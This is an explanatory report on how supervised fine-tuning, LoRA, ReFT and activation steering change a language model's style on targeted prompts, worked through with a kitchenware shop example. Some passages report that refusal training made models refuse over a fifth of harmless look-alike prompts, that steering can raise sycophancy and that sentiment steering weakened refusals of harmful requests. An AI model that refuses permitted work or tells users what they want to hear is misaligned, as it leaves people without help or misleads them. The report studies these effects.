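# How supervised fine-tuning and activation steering change a language model's behaviour on targeted prompts

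## Language models, their activations and a targeted change of style

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The people who run one often want to change how it writes in one kind of situation and leave the rest of its writing unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on prompts paired with the desired responses. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. Both are compared against the usual third option, a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's text. It serves as the baseline because it requires no training or access to the model's internals.

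### From text to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the software draws a word according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The software repeats these steps to generate a whole reply, stopping when the model produces a special end marker.

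A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an Einstein paper whose German title has 12 words and 27 tokens. The software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token during training.

The standard design for these networks is the transformer, a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. At each token's position the layers share a running list of numbers called the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream at any point is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers. Each layer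 takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms come from the two parts of the layer. The first part, attention (MHA), is the only one that brings in information from other positions. Through it, the word "refund" near the start of a message can affect a reply that begins a hundred tokens later. The second part, a feed-forward network (FFN), works on each position separately.

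An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same should hold for numbers that someone adds from outside the model, so an intervention at a single layer may affect the output.

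After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{z_a - z_b}.$$

The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits, and raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. If "Hi" has a logit of 2 at the start of a reply and "Dear" has a logit of 0, "Hi" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Dear". Adding 3 to the logit of "Dear" makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "Hi". Opening with "Dear" also makes later formal wording more likely, because each prediction depends on the tokens already written, and text that opens with "Dear"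 usually continues formally. As long as the rule for drawing tokens stays the same, any method of changing a model's style has to change the logits.

### Weights and activations

The numbers inside the layers' matrices are the model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes its activations afresh from each text, so they differ between a complaint about a late parcel and a request for a soup recipe.

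Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes a model's context and activations but not its weights, so whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends. A system prompt lasts longer only because the software inserts it again each time. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate.

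*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by the same distinction: fine-tuning modifies weights, prompting modifies the input and steering modifies activations. The methods also differ in how easily an operator can undo them. An operator can undo steering by turning off the code that adds the vector, and can undo a system prompt by deleting it. The paper counts fine-tuning as hard to reverse, although keeping a copy of the old weights makes this much easier.

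The classification is based on where each method intervenes, but all three methods change the model's activations. Fine-tuning changes them through the weights, prompting changes them through the input text, and steering changes them directly. The three methods can therefore be compared by the activations they produce.

### A target style and its prompts

A target style is the way someone wants the model to answer. The targeted prompts are the class $T$ of prompts on which they want that style, and all other prompts are untargeted. Let $p(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the original and changed models, respectively, give response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a prompt in $T$, responses drawn from $q$ should have the target style and give the user the same information as responses drawn from $p$. For a prompt outside $T$, $q$ should be as close to $p$ as possible. The two models'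 responses need not match word for word, since even the original model can answer the same question in different words.

Ostermann and colleagues call a method specific if it produces the intended change with little effect on other behaviour. Leakage occurs when the target style appears in responses to untargeted prompts.

The running example is an invented kitchenware shop whose assistant chats with customers in a breezy tone. The shop wants the assistant to answer complaints formally and leave its other answers unchanged. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle has arrived with a cracked lid. The original model answers, "Oh no, sorry about that! Send us a photo and we'll pop a new lid in the post." The changed model should answer, "We apologise for the damage to your order. Please send us a photograph, and we will post a replacement lid." Both replies apologise, ask for a photograph and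 promise a new lid. If a customer asks how to descale the kettle, the changed model should give the same breezy answer as the original.

Some prompts are hard to classify as inside or outside the targeted class of complaints. One message may complain about a third late delivery and then ask whether a blender can crush ice. An employee may paste in a complaint and ask for a summary, so that the prompt contains a complaint but isn't one. A customer may complain so politely that no single word identifies the message as a complaint. The shop has to decide how to classify such cases before anyone measures leakage, because a formal summary for the employee counts as a success if the prompt is in the targeted class and as leakage otherwise.

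### Style, content and ability

For a language model, style usually means register, length, format and tone. Lambert uses the word more narrowly, for the manner of an answer, and keeps "format" for its structure, such as headings and bulleted lists. Content is what the answer tells the user. Ability is what the model can get right, such as arithmetic or factual recall. Style, content and ability are easy to tell apart in the kettle replies, but the distinction does not always hold.

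Researchers on text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, have struggled for years to separate style from content. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of the field, starts from the linguists' view that style is how a writer conveys meaning. It then reports that the field works with a looser definition, in which style is whatever label distinguishes one collection of texts from another. By that definition the sentiment of a product review is a style, even though turning a positive review into a negative one changes its content. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), a later overview, notes that some of the field's tasks rest on the assumption that each token carries either style or content, but not both.

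*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) uses the term "style entanglement" for two ways in which that assumption fails. Rewriting an expert's text for lay readers can lose detail while keeping the meaning, and changing sentiment can alter the meaning while keeping most of the detail. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) is stricter, concluding that an attribute is not a proper goal for style transfer if a text cannot take it on without losing content. Formality looks like one of the easier cases, but changing "we'll sort it" to "we will investigate the matter" still alters the content, because it promises the customer less.

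ormality looks like one of the easier cases.

Ability is harder still to separate from style. The paper *LIMA* proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in its first, large-scale training, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert rejects this for modern models, whose later training includes reinforcement learning that raises their scores on reasoning tests. But he accepts that lighter training, of the kind used to specialise a model, mostly brings out what the model has already learned. Training on a few thousand formal replies to complaints would be light in this sense, so one might expect it to change the model's style but not its ability.

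Fine-tuning a model to change its style can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer while conveying the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. The team also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the originals to 13 points below, and the team concluded that warmth had caused the warm models' extra errors.

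Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies often harmed the models as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the original replies and rose to 0.41 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions. Their results are uneven, however, as training on the original replies raised another model's score on an honesty test from 0.31 to 0.63.

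The two teams used different controls, which may explain part of the disagreement. Direct, concise replies may suit factual questions better than ordinary chat replies do, and the cold-trained models were also much larger than Llama-3.1-8B. This evidence does not settle whether warmth itself reduces accuracy. Either way, training the kitchenware shop's model on formal replies could change how often its answers are right. To find out whether formality is responsible, the shop would need to train a second model on the same complaints with the replies left in the old breezy style.

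Shi and colleagues also tested a training set closer to the shop's plan, with 4,803 examples in which the type of prompt determined the tone: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for prompts that invite the model to agree with a user's opinion. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that resisted such invitations rose from 0.037 to 0.096, while training on uniformly warm replies to the same prompts left it at 0.037. The score on a programming test fell from 0.43 to 0.32. The gain in resistance is hard to attribute to tone alone, because a firm reply to a mistaken user normally also disagrees with the user, which is a difference in content.

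The shop's request therefore raises three questions: what each method changes inside the model, how to describe that change in numbers or words, and what measurements would show that replies to complaints have become formal while other replies have stayed the same.

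## What supervised fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes some training examples, computes the probability the model gives to the desired responses, and adjusts the weights to raise it. For the kitchenware shop, one training example pairs the complaint about the cracked kettle lid with the formal reply the shop would like to send.

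### One training step

The software runs the model on the prompt followed by the response. At each position in the response it records the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. A token with probability 0.90 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.20 adds 1.61. The sum has no terms for the prompt's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write complaints.

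When this formula is used to change a model's style, the model always predicts the next token of the written reply from that reply's earlier tokens, never from words of its own. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) calls SFT "off-policy" for this reason. Once deployed, the model has to continue its own words, which may begin in ways that the training replies never did. The formula also treats all response tokens alike, whether they carry register or content. If the shop's formal replies include promises of a replacement more often than the old breezy ones did, training will make such promises more likely along with the formal wording.

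The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The software moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, the software averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and an optimiser such as AdamW rescales each weight's step based on the size of that weight's recent gradients.

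A three-token example shows what one step does. Suppose that the reply to a complaint can open only with "Dear", "Hi" or "Sorry", that the model gives these words probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and that the target is "Dear". The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. That gives

$$(0.20 - 1,\; 0.50,\; 0.30) = (-0.8,\; 0.5,\; 0.3).$$

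A step of size 1 against this gradient adds 0.8 to the logit of "Dear" and subtracts 0.5 from "Hi" and 0.3 from "Sorry". After softmax the probabilities are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.78. A second step on the same example would raise the logit of "Dear" by less, because its gradient is now only −0.54.

The example makes one simplification by changing the logits directly. Real training changes the weights that produce the logits, and those weights are also used for every other prompt.

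### Training a small matrix instead of the whole model

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, LoRA trains $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers per matrix, against $n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$ for the full matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. With $r = 1$, $BA$ adds a single fixed direction to the matrix's output, at a strength that depends on the input.

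The saving is mostly in memory, because the optimiser keeps running averages for each number it trains. The size of the saving depends on the rank and on which matrices get an addition. The method's original paper, *LoRA* (2021), adapted only two of the attention matrices in most of its experiments. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) adapted four kinds of attention matrix in Gemma 2 9B. It trained 4.5 million numbers at rank 4 (0.048% of the model's roughly 9 billion parameters) and 35.8 million at rank 32 (0.387%).

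LoRA does almost as well as full fine-tuning on the training task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compares the two methods on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using four datasets from real business customers. The comparison uses validation loss, the same loss as in training but computed on held-out examples. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In a smaller test on two of the models, raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64 and hardly at all beyond that.

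### Why other prompts change too

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives how a training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another. Suppose the model trains on prompt $x$ with a one-token target $y$, and let $J(x)$ be the table of derivatives of each logit at $x$ with respect to each weight.

First, the training step changes the weights by $-\eta J(x)^\top (p(x) - e_y)$. Here $p(x)$ is the list of the model's probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, so their difference is the error from the three-token example. Second, the new weights shift the logits at another prompt $x'$ by about $J(x')$ times that change. Third, softmax converts the shift in logits into a shift in log-probabilities. Together these steps give

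$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \underbrace{\left(I - \mathbf{1}\,p(x')^\top\right)}_{\text{softmax term}} \; \underbrace{J(x')\,J(x)^\top}_{\text{similarity kernel}} \; \underbrace{\left(p(x) - e_y\right)}_{\text{error}}$$

The error depends only on the training example. The similarity kernel measures how much the two prompts' logits depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is zero, training on $x$ does not change the model's predictions at $x'$. The softmax term takes each logit's change and subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities at $x'$, because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

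The formula is an approximation whose error grows with the square of the learning rate. It also assumes plain gradient descent on one example, whereas AdamW rescales the step for each weight. It is therefore more useful for explaining which prompts make a response more or less likely after training than for predicting exact probabilities.

Suppose the model in the three-token example starts with the same probabilities, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, at a second prompt. The kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for every token, but this example simplifies it to a single number, which is 1 between the complaint and itself and 0.5 between the complaint and the second prompt. Training on the complaint then shifts the second prompt's logits by half as much, +0.4, −0.25 and −0.15. This raises the probability of "Dear" there from 0.20 to about 0.32, although no training example contained that prompt.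 The formula gives a close approximation, 0.33. The average logit shift, weighted by probability, is −0.09, so the formula raises the log-probability of "Dear" by 0.4 + 0.09 = 0.49, which multiplies 0.20 by about 1.63.

The effect also depends on the starting probabilities. If the second prompt's probabilities had started at 0.01 for "Dear", 0.90 for "Hi" and 0.09 for "Sorry", the same shift would have raised "Dear" only to about 0.02. Someone who read a dozen replies would probably not notice the change, even though the probability of "Dear" had nearly doubled.

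The kernel is also why fine-tuning works on new prompts in the targeted class. The shop cannot write a reply to every possible complaint, so it relies on training with some complaints to change the model's replies to others. The same mechanism can change the model's answer to a question about descaling.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) first illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. Training a network to label an image as "4" raised the probability of "4" for images of a nine, which looks similar, but hardly changed it for images of a zero. The similarities between digits stayed fairly constant during most of the training.

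Ren extended the formula to a language model's whole responses by adding up the effects of their tokens. The kernel then compares positions in a text, each consisting of a prompt and the response so far. He fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The target responses became steadily more probable, and scrambled versions steadily less so. Rephrased versions first gained probability and then lost it. Ren's explanation is that the rephrasings gain from their similarity to the target while the error is large. Once the model fits the target well, this gain fades, and the target's rising share of the total probability pushes the rephrasings down. If formal replies behave the same way, short training should favour formal replies in general, while long training should favour the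 exact wordings in the shop's file.

The probability of one kind of response, the correct answer to a different training prompt, rose throughout. Training on that other pair raised the answer's probability directly, and the increase carried over to prompts where the answer made no sense. Ren hypothesizes that this explains one type of false statement in fine-tuned models, in which a model repeats something that was right in another context. For example, the shop's model might respond to a customer with a late parcel by politely offering a new kettle lid.

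Ren varied the responses, but the shop is more concerned with what happens when the prompt varies. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured the kernel between prompts, using an approximation because the full calculation does not fit in memory. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. During training they tracked the kernel among harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The kernel between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout training, and the models came to refuse more than a fifth of the look-alikes.

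That is only a correlation, but Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention. Before the refusal training, they trained the models to give the two kinds of prompt different activations at a middle layer, and this reduced false refusals. They also proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the kernel cannot be large if the two prompts' activations at that layer are sufficiently dissimilar by a particular weighted measure. It therefore makes sense to check for false refusals on prompts that the model represents similarly to those it is trained to refuse.

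### Prompts absent from the training data

The loss is computed only on the response tokens in the training data. If a shop fine-tunes a model only on formal replies to complaints, one version might still answer descaling questions casually while another answers everything formally. Both could reach the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour the first.

The effect on the model's reply to a descaling question then depends on the question's kernel with the complaints and on the other examples in the training data. The kernel is unlikely to be close to zero, since both kinds of prompt begin with the same system prompt and are followed by the opening of a reply in the same chat. Suppose the shop adds the second prompt from the three-token example to its data, with "Hi" as the target, and trains on it after the complaint.

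| State of the model | "Dear" | "Hi" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Complaint, after a step on the complaint | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Second prompt, after the same step | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Second prompt, after a further step towards "Hi" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Complaint, after that further step | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The added example brings "Dear" on the second prompt back to about where it started. It also reverses some of the gain on the complaint, where "Dear" drops from 0.46 to 0.39, because a step on either prompt also shifts the other. With more steps on both examples, the model can still separate the two prompts, since at a kernel of 0.5 a step on one shifts the other by less. If the kernel were 1, every step would shift both prompts by the same amount, and no amount of such data would separate them.

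An example of ordinary behaviour also has more effect once the model's behaviour has begun to drift. If the model gives "Hi" a probability of 0.98 in reply to a question, the error for that token is only 0.02, and the example hardly changes the weights. If training on complaints has pushed the probability down to 0.60, the same example produces an error of 0.40, which is 20 times as large. Ordinary examples can therefore limit leakage while having little effect on a model that isn't leaking.

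### Learning rate

A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, and it seems to harm a model's abilities outside the training task more, even when the model learns that task equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) trained models to the same SFT loss at different learning rates and then tested their general abilities on six other tasks. The models trained at higher rates scored lower.

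Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on tests of the model's earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, the settings that gave the best new-task score gained 2.2 points over settings chosen for new and old abilities together, but lost 7.1 points more on the old abilities.

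Careful settings did not always prevent losses elsewhere. On questions from the American bar examination, the best compromise improved the model's performance by 23.3 points but lowered its performance elsewhere by 9.9 points. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 2 points elsewhere, the gain shrank to 7.3. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger loss, with fine-tuned models scoring an average of 33.2 points lower than their parent models on general abilities. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but a large drop in one study is weak evidence that SFT necessarily causes one.

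*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) took very small models pretrained on English and trained them on Spanish to a fixed loss at several learning rates. Lower rates reduced the forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns, and eventually a lower rate only made training take longer. The decomposition suggests a reason. Its main term depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which stays about the same when smaller steps cover the same distance. The leftover error depends on the square of the learning rate, so its total shrinks as the steps get smaller. A low rate would then remove the damage from overlarge steps but not the effect carried over by the kernel.

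Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the runs that did not. Most of the damage appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or an answer that follows instructions, while scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable. A shop that checked its new model only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of the change. All these experiments measured abilities, so a model that answered a descaling question formally would not score lower for it.

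LoRA needs a different learning rate from full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues got the lowest validation loss with a rate of about 0.001 for LoRA at every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Learning rates also complicate the common claim that LoRA forgets less. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. But in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned roughly as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and also forgot roughly as much. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate, and that at a suitable rate it can learn more and forget less than LoRA. The shop has good reason to choose LoRA for its lower cost, but should not rely on it to protect the replies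 to other prompts.

### Number of passes and amount of data

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four and eight epochs (passes over the whole training set). Validation loss reached its lowest point by about the second epoch and then rose, a sign that the models were fitting the particular wording of the training responses. But when a judge model scored the outputs against each customer's own standard, the scores held steady or improved up to the eighth epoch.

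In about half the cases, extra epochs made the models worse at following general instructions, such as a request to answer in a set number of words. The largest drop came from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the "support" dataset, where the share of these instructions it followed correctly fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. The learning rate may again explain part of it. In a single eight-epoch run that kept the rate constant instead of lowering it towards the end, the share was 0.15, compared with 0.39 under the usual schedule, although validation loss was nearly the same.

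Stopping training early has limited benefit. Joshi and colleagues observed that severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer epochs would not have prevented it. The right number of epochs also varies with the set-up. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that its models could train on the target data for 64 epochs before they began to overfit.

When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with new examples, keeping the total number processed the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Tripling the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples in a single epoch cut the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, and these percentage reductions were nearly the same for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Even with more data, four epochs gave a higher loss than one or two.

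These results concern how well a model fits its task, and training on more complaints would not by itself teach the model how to respond to other messages. Within the targeted class, variety should help for the reason Ren's rephrasings suggest. Formal replies to a thousand different complaints share little except their register, so the training steps mainly reinforce formality, whereas ten passes over a hundred complaints about kettles would also reinforce content about kettles.

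## What activation steering changes

In activation steering, the software takes the activation $h$ at a chosen layer while the model runs and replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The later layers process $h'$ like any other activation. To use the method, the kitchenware shop has to choose a vector, a layer, a strength and the tokens at which to add the vector.

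### Finding the vector

The standard way to find $d$ is to compare the model's activations on two sets of texts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question. One ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The team recorded the activation at the letter, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged over the $N$ pairs:

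$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

The steering vector is the difference in means between the paired activations. Anything that affects both activations in a pair equally, such as the topic of the question, cancels out. Averaging over many pairs shrinks accidental differences, so the team used hundreds of pairs, whereas an earlier method used one. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU because the model only has to process the texts.

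For the shop, each pair could be one complaint with a formal reply and a breezy reply. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first for how formal the text is and the second for how much it resembles a complaint. If the formal replies give (1.5, 1.1) and (1.3, 0.8), and the matching breezy replies give (0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.0), the differences are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is $d = (1, 0)$, and adding it to an activation changes only formality.

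### Contrast texts that differ in more than style

The subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, intended or not. Suppose the shop takes its breezy replies from recipe requests instead, with activations of (0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The average difference is then (1, 0.45). Adding half of this vector makes a reply more formal but also moves the activation towards complaints, so the model may apologise to a customer who asked for a soup recipe.

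*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the differences that can enter a vector in this way, and warns that some imbalance can remain even after deliberate balancing. Panickssery and colleagues' pairs differed in the answer letter as well as the behaviour. The letter difference cancels out only if the wanted answer is A about as often as B.

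The problem is worse when the unwanted difference coincides almost exactly with the intended one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that label pairs of sentences as "entailment" or "contradiction". On the contradiction items, the models nearly always output "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. A vector built from these successes and failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one word over the other. One such vector reduced accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

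The shop can avoid most of this by writing two replies to each complaint with the same content and about the same length. Even then, the model may represent formality and some other property in overlapping directions. If the two directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding $\alpha$ times the first also adds $0.3\alpha$ along the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

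### Layer and strength

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every layer in turn, with strengths of −1 and 1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect was largest at around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The activations differed by answer letter in earlier layers and began to differ by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, sometimes quite suddenly from one layer to the next.

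Steering may have no visible effect if the strength is too low, and it damages the text if the strength is too high. Panickssery and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human readers rated open-ended answers lower in quality at larger strengths, so they limited the range. Operators usually choose a strength by having the model write replies at several strengths, scoring the replies with a judge model, and keeping the strength that scores best. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) report that this search took about 65 minutes per task on Llama-3.1-8B.

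A fixed strength also adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. With $d = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a reply with a formality of 0.5 moves to 1.0, and one already at 1.0 moves to 1.5, which may be further than the model ever goes without steering.

### Training the vector

A difference in means describes how activations differ when the model reads two kinds of text. It doesn't test what the model will write once $d$ is added to its activations. The alternative is to train $d$ by gradient descent on target responses, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but with all the weights frozen. Like fine-tuned weights, the trained vector can pick up the responses' content along with their style.

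*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of vector on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into relevant and fluent answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Difference-in-means vectors scored 0.297 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.322 on Gemma-2-9B, while trained vectors scored 0.663 and 0.788. The gap could be smaller for the shop, because making an answer formal is a different task from working a concept into it.

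Those vectors had been trained at varying strengths, and each still needed a search for the best strength afterwards. Vectors trained with the strength fixed at 1 scored only 0.072 and 0.024, even after such a search. To make the search unnecessary, Bao and colleagues trained the strength and the direction together. One training step changes their product by

$$\Delta(\alpha d) = (\Delta\alpha)\,d + \alpha\,(\Delta d) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta d)$$

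The first term vanishes if $d$ is tiny, and the second if $\alpha$ is tiny. The team worked out how the terms scale for activations of $n$ numbers and concluded that the learning rate for $\alpha$ should scale as $\sqrt{n}$ and the rate for $d$ as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Joint training raised the scores to 0.736 and 0.821, without a search for each new vector.

The choice of loss also affects how well steering works. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains on preferences between responses and reports better steering than with the ordinary loss on four sizes of Gemma model. A preference loss suits the shop's data because a formal and a breezy reply to the same complaint have the same content, and a loss based on the difference between them should give that content less weight.

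### ReFT

Representation fine-tuning, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), trains a more flexible change than a fixed vector. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation of $n$ numbers with

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ and $W$ have $r$ rows and $n$ columns, $b$ has $r$ numbers, and the rows of $R$ are perpendicular and have length 1. $Rh$ is the activation's current position along $r$ directions, and $Wh + b$ is the position to which the method moves it. Everything perpendicular to those directions stays the same. Training uses the loss on target responses and keeps the model's weights frozen. In its experiments LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer numbers than LoRA.

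The case $r = 1$ shows how this relates to a steering vector. Write the single row of $R$ as $u$ and the single row of $W$ as $w$:

$$\Phi(h) = h + (w \cdot h + b - u \cdot h)\,u$$

If $w = u$, this is $h + bu$, which adds a plain steering vector with strength $b$. If $w = 0$, the position along $u$ becomes $b$ whatever it was before, so when $b = 1$, replies with formality 0.5 and 0.9 both end at 1.0. With other values of $w$, the size of the change depends on other properties of the activation, possibly including whether the message is a complaint.

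A simpler version, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and the requirement that the rows be perpendicular, and uses $h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b)$. This is close to LoRA's formula, but it acts on activations instead of weights.

### Token positions

A steering vector can be added at every token, only at the tokens of the reply, or only at some tokens of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the user's prompt. ReFT edits the activations of a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, but not those of the reply. These edits still affect the reply because attention in later layers carries information from the edited prompt tokens to each new token.

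Bao and colleagues proposed prompt-only steering vectors because vectors applied to the full sequence can severely harm a model's other abilities. They steered three models towards 50 concepts and tested them on tinyGSM8K, a short version of the GSM8K mathematics test. The prompt-only vectors acted on four tokens, and both kinds of vector had jointly trained steering strengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

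| Model | Unsteered | Concept requested in the prompt | Vector on full sequence | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

Full-sequence steering reduced performance by 68 to 90 percentage points, while prompt-only steering reduced it by 19 to 29. Full-sequence steering likely does more damage because a worked solution has many steps that depend on earlier ones, and adding a vector at every token disturbs each step.

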